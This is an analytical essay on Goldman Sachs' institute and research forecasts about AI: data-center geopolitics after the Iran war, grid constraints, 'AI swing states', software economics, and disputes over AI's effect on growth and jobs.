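At the institute's London summit in November 2025, Cohen spoke of "a tale of two Middle Easts", one unstable and the other, mainly the Gulf states, heading toward growth and new technology. A few months later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz nearly stopped, and Goldman Sachs Research called the result the largest energy supply disruption in history. According to Defense.info, the war included the first deliberate physical attacks on private data centers. Iran's Revolutionary Guard then named dozens of facilities run by Microsoft, Google and other American firms as targets.

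Cohen had asked whether the Gulf's rulers would stay loyal. The war exposed a different danger, which is that even a friendly government's data centers are within range of Iranian drones. He did tell listeners in 2024 to watch the fighting in the region, but because it might lead to a diplomatic bargain. Some of the advantages he listed now also look like weaknesses. Coastal sites make it easier to cool chips, but those on the Persian Gulf face Iran across the water. The undersea cables he valued carry 90 percent of data traffic between Europe and Asia, and they have critical nodes in the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf.

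Defending such sites is expensive. As The Bhutanese's *The Global AI Threat Has Arrived* points out, the United States and its allies have to protect bases, ports, oil fields, data centers and networks across the Gulf, while Iran can attack one weak point with cheap, mass-produced drones. The Gulf could still suit some purposes. If a site that answers customers' questions goes offline, its operator can shift the work to servers elsewhere, at some cost. A months-long training run or a government's confidential system would be much harder to move, so a company would now want a very good reason to put either there.

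The war strengthens the case for building data centers in democracies. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that the future of AI should be built in "the free world" and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. Abundant energy is already drawing investment to Canada, Australia and the Nordic region, according to Geopolitical Futures' *The Great Data Center Race*.

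But Cohen's doubts about democracies have also held up. The Washington Examiner's *Why the Nordics are emerging as the world’s AI infrastructure superpower* reports that Norwegians are arguing over land, who should get the electricity and whether data centers do enough for the country. The backers of a new AI hub at Narvik, in Norway's far north, present it as a foundation for European digital sovereignty. Europeans who want to depend less on foreign-controlled infrastructure presumably have American companies partly in mind, so the United States can't assume that an ally's data centers will be available for its overflow.

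### The grid at home

A lack of available power is still delaying data center construction in the United States. Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, describes a report from Goldman's investment bankers, who help finance such projects and are separate from the institute. About 2,600 gigawatts of proposed power plants and storage projects are waiting for grid connections. That is more than twice the grid's current capacity, though developers will never build many of these projects. The median project takes about five years from application to commercial operation.

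Data centers also face local opposition. The bankers counted 86 projects that developers had canceled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, and linked 76 of them directly to opposition from people nearby. These figures support Cohen's 2024 claim that America's problem was less a lack of energy than "not in my backyard".

They give less support to his conclusion that the capacity would have to go abroad. The same bankers expect the power demand of the world's data centers to grow by 170 percent between 2025 and 2030, with more than 60 percent of the growth in the United States. Goldman Sachs Research projected about $1 trillion of AI-related investment worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion, or 58 percent, in the United States. According to Mills, technology companies are considering paying directly for the power plants and transmission lines they need because the grid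 is crowded.

Cohen said that foreign sites would only "augment and supplement" American ones, and on that reading he has been right so far. But that limited role makes the choice of host country less important than he suggested when he called it the most urgent question in AI. His deadline of 12 to 18 months passed in the spring of 2026 with most of the growth still planned for America. Long delays there may yet push more of it abroad. They could also give demand time to catch up with spending, as Mills notes, in which case some of the overflow to other countries would never happen.

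### The AI swing states of 2026

In early December 2026 Goldman returned to the countries that the two powers need. It shared a report on "AI swing states" first with the news site Axios, according to Zapponini (2026), in *Non solo Cina e Usa*, an article in the Italian magazine Formiche. The idea is recognizably Cohen's, but press accounts credit the bank as a whole, so it would be rash to treat every judgment in the report as the institute's. It divides the countries into four groups:

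| Group | What they have | Members | Not on Cohen and Lee's 2023 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial gatekeepers | Chipmaking abilities that are hard to copy | Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan | Germany |
| Capacity builders | Capital, energy and infrastructure | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Australia | Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Australia |
| Innovation hubs | Researchers and engineers | United Kingdom, France, Canada, Israel | France, Canada |
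| Demand creators | Large markets that could affect how companies design and sell AI | India, Brazil, Indonesia | Brazil, Indonesia |

*高盛报告：AI繁荣有望催生新型地缘政治权力玩家* (2026), another account, from the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, gives the same groups but leaves out Taiwan, which is probably the most important name on the list and which Beijing claims as its territory.

All eight countries from 2023 are still on the list, which has doubled to sixteen. The capacity builders changed most. Three of the four are new, as one would expect after three years in which power and construction became the main constraints. Canada, which Cohen recommended in 2024 for its land and energy, is now listed for its researchers. Indonesia, which he had thought too likely to pass capacity to China, is listed for its customers. Neither account mentions the Nordic countries, although they were among his preferred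 hosts and are attracting data centers. The longer list is also less useful to a company deciding which governments to watch.

Like Cohen and Lee in 2023, Goldman's analysts think these countries have a brief opportunity to turn the world's dependence on them into lasting influence.

The analysts' warnings are more useful. If funding for AI tightens, they expect countries with sovereign wealth to gain bargaining power. If demand disappoints, the same countries could be left subsidizing idle data centers. Both could easily happen at once, since investors tend to pull back when customers don't appear. Saudi Arabia or Qatar might then be in demand as an investor while its own data centers stood half empty.

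The analysts also caution that economic leverage may not turn into geopolitical autonomy. A Gulf state can own the land, the power plant and the building while Washington licenses the chips and an American company runs the cloud service. That state hosts AI but has little control over it, which falls well short of sovereign AI. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* warns of "AI coercion", in which one country uses AI systems, networks or hardware, or withholds them, to influence another. Gulf governments could see the "binary choice" that reassured Cohen as a similar kind of pressure. It gives them a reason to seek other suppliers as soon as they can, which makes his ten-year question harder to answer.

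The gatekeepers have a stronger position because their products are hard to replace, but the leverage often belongs mainly to a company rather than to its government. The Dutch government, for example, can restrict ASML's exports but can't direct its engineering, and ASML depends on foreign customers and suppliers.

High-income countries hold 77 percent of the world's data center capacity and low-income countries less than 0.1 percent, according to the report, which calls countries without AI resources or infrastructure "AI deserts". But the location of data centers only partly determines who benefits from AI. Patterson (2026), in *AI’s Economic Winners*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that no one can name the biggest winners with much confidence, because so much depends on how AI develops and how countries respond. The East African cassava farmers with a small model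 on their phones are using AI in a place that Goldman's map would probably show as a desert.

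## The economics of deploying AI, and disagreement inside the bank

A data center pays for itself only if customers find enough profitable work for it. The institute has written about that work in essays on software, agents and robots. Goldman Sachs Research has tried to quantify it, but its staff disagree about the numbers.

### Cheaper code and weaker software companies

*The Deflation of Software* (Lucas, 2024) argues that AI could make software more common and software companies less powerful. Matthew Lucas, a technology banker at Goldman and a fellow of the institute that year, reasons that once AI makes code cheaper by writing much of it, companies can build tools they used to rent, so vendors lose the power to raise prices. Companies also have to find the money for AI, most of which goes to chipmakers and hyperscalers. Simple applications that mainly streamline office routines would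 be the easiest to replace.

Lucas did not expect the large vendors to collapse. Their customers' data is hard to move, their users know the product, and their salespeople know the buyers. AI had mainly weakened another advantage, the work that went into turning a customer's business rules into code. If the data stays where it is, a vendor could survive for a long time as something like a data warehouse with an AI interface. Lucas also thought that exporters of programming such as India might lose work, and that Middle Eastern states with money but few developers might catch up. The United States could lose some of the influence it gets from dominating packaged software.

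Lucas's evidence was thin. The claim that AI already wrote 46 percent of new code came from GitHub, which sells an AI coding tool. Only four software companies had gone public since 2021, against 101 from 2016 to 2021, but higher interest rates probably explain much of that. Lucas also pointed to Salesforce, whose shares fell 20 percent in a day after weak results. There were other explanations, and a single fall can't settle which was right. In *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg 2024), Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, had said the same fall showed investors losing patience with AI spending that brought in little revenue. In that issue, the software analyst Kash Rangan put the industry's disappointing forecasts down partly to interest rates.

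Two years later the idea was mainstream. New AI agents for writing software had set off a sharp re-rating of software shares, according to Goldman Sachs, and its research arm devoted an issue to the question. In that issue, *Will AI Eat Software?*, Nathan, Grimberg and Rhodes quote the bank's analyst Gabriela Borges, who thinks established companies could end up better placed because they copy quickly and have strong defenses. Rick Sherlund, a veteran software analyst, replies that those defenses give the companies time but that AI will very likely erode them.

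Share prices reflect investors' fears, but customers have changed their spending more slowly. A Goldman survey in 中金在线's *高盛研报：AI总投资近6000亿美元，拉动美国GDP约0.1个百分点* (2026), a Chinese digest of an August report by the bank's economists, found that companies cover two thirds of their AI costs by cutting other spending. That supports Lucas's point about budgets, but the cuts are still small because 89 percent of the companies spent only 1 to 5 percent of their technology budgets on AI. Lucas also predicted that struggling software companies would merge, and his department advises on such deals.

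### Agents and world models

In *Goldman Sachs Global Institute co-head*, an August commentary for Fortune, Lee (2026) extends the argument from writing software to using it. AI agents, which pursue a goal for a user with some independence, don't need attractive screens. They use a program through its API, which lets one piece of software give instructions to another. Lee expects more "headless" software built for these agents. The company's stored data would keep its value, but the vendor could charge less for the product around it and might have to bill by use or by result.

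Lee sees the same thing happening to shopping. An agent can compare far more stores than a person can, has no habits, and might put every sweater or light bulb out to bid. Brand loyalty would matter less, and so would the search advertising that pays for much of the web. But he also describes companies already tuning their sites to attract agents. If they do that well, the bidding may be less fierce than he imagines.

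Lee relies mostly on examples and on remarks by executives, several of whom sell the infrastructure he describes. In one example, workers at a Walmart near Dallas cut openings in the walls so staff could load delivery drones from the sales floor. The head of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said in June that bots were generating more online traffic than people, though a bot that visits a page may never buy anything. Lee admits that many of the changes are at an early stage and doesn't estimate how much software vendors stand to lose.

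The institute had asked a broader question in the title of an October 2024 essay, *Will AI lead to superintelligence or just super-automation?* In *When AI Learns How the World Works*, Lee and Keyserling (2026) describe one route beyond automating office tasks. They think the next advances may come less from larger language models than from "world models", which simulate the results of an action before taking it.

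One kind of world model simulates physical things. A robot can fail to pick up a cup thousands of times in simulation, where failure does little harm, before it tries a real one. The other kind simulates people. A company could fill a virtual market or boardroom with agents that have goals and memories, simulate a crisis thousands of times and study the range of outcomes. Lee and Keyserling expect developers to combine both kinds with language models. A language model might extract the terms of a loan, while a physical model estimates how a hurricane season would change an insurer's losses.

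They point to prominent researchers who have committed their careers to the idea, including Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start a company around it. They also cite recent gains in coding and mathematics, where tests quickly show whether an answer works and training can reward correct answers. But they concede that nobody has an equally clear signal for recognizing when a remark erodes trust or a crisis has been misjudged. This is a serious problem for the social half of the idea, because a simulated boardroom can be convincing and wrong. Language models may also need less help than they suggest. In April they wrote that prediction alone was insufficient for coordinating complex company workflows, but by August Lee described agents built on language models that handled sophisticated workflows.

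Lee and Keyserling also ask whether forecasters are underestimating total spending on AI. If world models add to language models rather than replace them, the industry will need more compute than forecasts built around language models assume. They give no figure, expect world models to remain a small share of spending in the near term, and note that both kinds of model can run on the same chips. The question is reasonable, though Goldman finances data centers and so has an interest in higher spending.

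### The 2023 forecast

In March 2023, seven months before the institute began, Hatzius, Joseph Briggs and colleagues published Goldman's best-known AI forecast, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*. Briggs and his fellow economist Devesh Kodnani did most of the work. They started with O*NET, a US database that describes more than 900 occupations by 39 kinds of activity, and judged that AI could do 13 of those activities, including gathering information, scheduling and checking compliance with rules.

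O*NET also rates difficulty from 1 to 7, and Briggs and Kodnani assumed that AI could do tasks up to level 4. Working out the interest cost of financing a new building is rated 4, and analyzing the cost of medical care at every US hospital is rated 6. They excluded jobs with a lot of outdoor or physical work, weighted the remaining tasks by importance and complexity, and concluded that AI could automate a quarter of US work.

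To estimate the effect on growth, they assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where at least half the work was exposed, about 7 percent of US employment, and help workers in another 63 percent. They also assumed that most displaced workers would find new jobs that were only slightly less productive, and that all the workers AI helped would produce more. Under these assumptions, AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth, roughly doubling its recent pace, over the ten years after about half of businesses had adopted it. Other assumptions gave estimates from 0.3 to 2.9 points.

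AI in late 2026 can do many tasks above level 4 on O*NET's scale, so the central case's assumption about capability now looks conservative. The annual boost also depends on the speed of adoption, and would be only a third as large if the gains took thirty years to arrive instead of ten.

The global figures are harder to follow. Briggs and Kodnani estimated a boost of 1.4 points a year for ten years, which would add up to about 15 percent, but they put the gain in global GDP at 7 percent, or almost $7 trillion. They expected poorer countries to benefit later, which may explain part of the difference.

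Cohen and Lee repeated the forecast in December 2023 but misstated its upside case. They gave the baseline as 1.5 percent a year and nearly $7 trillion, which is roughly right, though it pairs a US growth rate with a global sum. They then described the upside as a "2.9% total uplift", but the 2.9 is percentage points per year for US productivity, which would come to about a third over a decade. Taken literally, their upside would be smaller than the 7 percent in the baseline.

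Cohen and Lee credited Research and warned that these outcomes were not guaranteed, but they left out the low case of 0.3 points. They also didn't mention that Briggs and his colleagues had added AI to their official forecast of US growth that autumn, which raised it by only 0.4 points a year by 2034.

### Acemoglu, Covello and the replies

Goldman Sachs Research published an argument against its own forecast in June 2024. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told Nathan and Grimberg that AI would raise US GDP by a total of about 0.9 percent over ten years. He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks and assumed that only 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks, would be worth automating within the decade. With average labor cost savings of 27 percent, he calculated a gain of at most 0.66 percent in total factor productivity, which measures output against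 labor and capital together. He cut this to 0.53 percent because some tasks are hard for AI to learn.

Briggs's comparable figures were 9.2 percent for productivity and 6.1 percent for GDP. He traced more than 80 percent of the productivity gap to his assumptions that AI would automate 25 percent of tasks and that displaced workers would add output in new jobs, as would new kinds of work. In support, he cited research finding that 60 percent of today's workers have occupations that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu answered that such new work is "not a law of nature" and depends on how people choose to use the technology.

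Much of the gap comes from timing, as Acemoglu said. His 4.6 percent counts only tasks that will be profitable to automate within ten years, while Briggs's 25 percent assumes full adoption. Briggs conceded that automating many tasks might not make financial sense even within a decade, which makes his ten-year figures look high. But Acemoglu's 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, whose costs may be a poor guide to those of software that reads and writes. The ten years run until 2034, so it is too early to know whose estimate is closer.

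Covello objected to the cost of the AI build-out, which Goldman put at more than $1 trillion over several years, and asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. He argued that the internet had been cheap from the start, and that Amazon could undersell bookshops because it had no shops to run. When his own team used AI to update its company models, the work was faster than when people did it but cost six times as much. He doubted that prices would fall far while Nvidia had no serious rival. He also argued that even useful automation might not raise profits, because competitors would buy the same tools and cut their prices.

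Rangan replied that technology does get cheaper. He said companies could match a $64,000 server from 1997 for a fiftieth of the price three years later. Covello thought the comparison failed because AI needs expensive chips in far greater numbers than the early internet needed servers. Rangan was also reassured that rich, established companies were doing the spending. Eric Sheridan, who covers internet companies, found that the industry's capital spending as a share of revenue was similar to that of earlier booms.

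Covello has so far been wrong about what AI can do. He found it unreliable even at basic summaries and guessed that enthusiasm might fade if important uses did not appear within 12 to 18 months. By 2026, AI agents were good enough to frighten software investors.

His question about returns is still open. Goldman strategist Ben Snider calculated that the big technology companies would need more than $1 trillion in annual profit to maintain their past returns on investment, compared with a consensus forecast of $450 billion for 2026, according to Fortune (2026). He assumed that capital spending would average $500 billion a year from 2025 to 2027. By August, analysts expected capital spending of about $800 billion in 2026 alone.

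The August report summarized by 中金在线 estimated that spending on AI services would grow by about $60 billion in 2026. That is small compared with the investment, though hyperscalers also earn money from AI through advertising and other products. Rangan's reassurance has also weakened, because the hyperscalers' capital spending was about to exceed the cash from their operations, and AI-related borrowing made up almost a quarter of new investment-grade bonds.

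### Why $581 billion adds so little to growth

Goldman's economists underestimated AI investment. In 2023 they forecast about $200 billion worldwide by 2025 (Goldman Sachs). *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (Goldman Sachs, 2026) forecasts $581 billion in the United States this year, or 1.8 percent of GDP, rising to 2.8 percent in 2028. Yet AI's net contribution to measured US growth is only about 0.1 percentage points, according to *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (Goldman Sachs, 2026).

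The main reason is imports. GDP measures what a country produces, but statisticians calculate it largely from what people, businesses and governments spend. Some of that money buys foreign goods, so they subtract imports. If an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $100, and US GDP stays the same. If the company pays American electricians $100 to wire the building, GDP rises by $100.

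About 0.5 percent of GDP is left once the economists remove imports and the items that official statistics treat as ingredients of other products, according to 中金在线. Growth then depends on how much larger that remainder is than it was the year before. The other figures in this table follow by arithmetic, ignoring inflation:

| | Dollars | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment in the US, 2026 | $581 billion | 1.8% |
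| Imports and items counted as ingredients | about $420 billion | about 1.3% |
| Part that counts toward GDP | about $160 billion | about 0.5% |
| Increase in that part needed to add 0.1 points to growth | about $32 billion | 0.1% |

Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports a similar calculation. AI-related spending contributed about 0.75 points before imports, and net imports of equipment subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14.

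The official figure is probably too low because it omits some investment in semiconductors. Goldman's economists estimate that a full count would give 0.3 points in 2026. They forecast a wider gap for 2027, with 0.6 points including semiconductors and 0.2 without, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). They expect spending on AI hardware and intellectual property to reach an annual rate of $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, nearly 4 percent of the economy.

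AI investment also displaces other activity, though less than many people assume. Goldman's Jessica Rindels and David Mericle found that data centers draw builders away from other projects because the profit margins are more than twice as high (Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026)). AI borrowing has raised other companies' interest costs by only 0.05 percentage points. The total displacement is roughly $50 billion in 2026.

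Jan Hatzius, the bank's chief economist, said that AI investment had added "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, but other economists find a larger effect. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* puts the contribution at 0.4 percentage points as officially measured, and Oliver Allen of Pantheon Macroeconomics told Fortune (2026) that AI-related sectors supplied 0.3 points in the first three quarters. Gizmodo cites a much larger estimate from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who attributed 92 percent of growth in early 2025 to information equipment and software. Furman's figure measures something different because it counts the spending before subtracting imports.

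These estimates are all about building AI. The 2023 forecast was about the gains from using it, which would appear later as higher output per worker.

### Jobs

Goldman's economists expect disruption without lasting mass unemployment. In 2025 they estimated that AI could displace 6 to 7 percent of US workers, mostly temporarily, according to Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*. Hatzius said in September 2026 that his best guess was that unemployment in ten years would be close to the current 4.1 percent.

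The bank supports this view by noting that new jobs have historically replaced those lost to automation. But in the 2023 forecast, Briggs and Kodnani cited work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo showing that technology has displaced workers faster than it has created new roles since the 1980s. They also accepted that AI could reduce demand for labor in the near term. Goldman Sachs Research later published an issue on whether to fear an AI "job apocalypse", for which Allison Nathan interviewed Acemoglu again.

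### How outsiders read it, and what the disagreement proves

Investors have tested their own assumptions against Goldman's growth estimates. A commentator for Advisor Perspectives (2026) wrote that AI spending was increasingly "the entire growth story", then explained why Goldman's figure for its contribution was so small. Morningstar disputes the bank's estimate for 2025 but describes it as perhaps the consensus among more sophisticated observers.

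News stories usually name the people behind a view, but their headlines often credit only Goldman. Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth* credits economists led by Hatzius, and Chief Investment Officer's *AI Will Have Big Effect on US Economy by 2027, Goldman Says* names Briggs and Kodnani. The institute's press page lists a CNBC headline that identifies Lee only as "Goldman Sachs' George Lee". None of these outlets presented an institute essay as a Research forecast, but someone who reads only the headlines would think the bank has a single opinion.

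The bank adds to the confusion on the podcasts that Lee co-hosts and on its September 2026 web page about AI and the economy. The page features Hatzius, who runs Research, but carries a notice that the material is not a product of Research.

The disagreement is good evidence that Research does not enforce a house view on AI. Covello spoke of a bubble while running equity research at a bank that profits from the boom, and Hatzius's "basically zero" comment weakened an argument that helps sell AI shares. In the 2023 forecast, the economists certified that the firm's business had not influenced their views, and disclosed that analysts' pay depends partly on the bank's profits, including investment banking profits.

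This independence doesn't automatically extend to the institute. The arguments took place within Research or between its staff and outside guests, and the institute's essays carry disclaimers instead of an analyst's certification. Covello's doubts also didn't threaten much business. He advised investors to keep their shares in chipmakers, utilities and hyperscalers, because bubbles can take a long time to burst. It is also easier to doubt the economics of a whole industry than those of one company while colleagues are selling its shares. A skeptical report on Anthropic, whose public offering Goldman helped to lead in November, would be a harder test of Research's independence.
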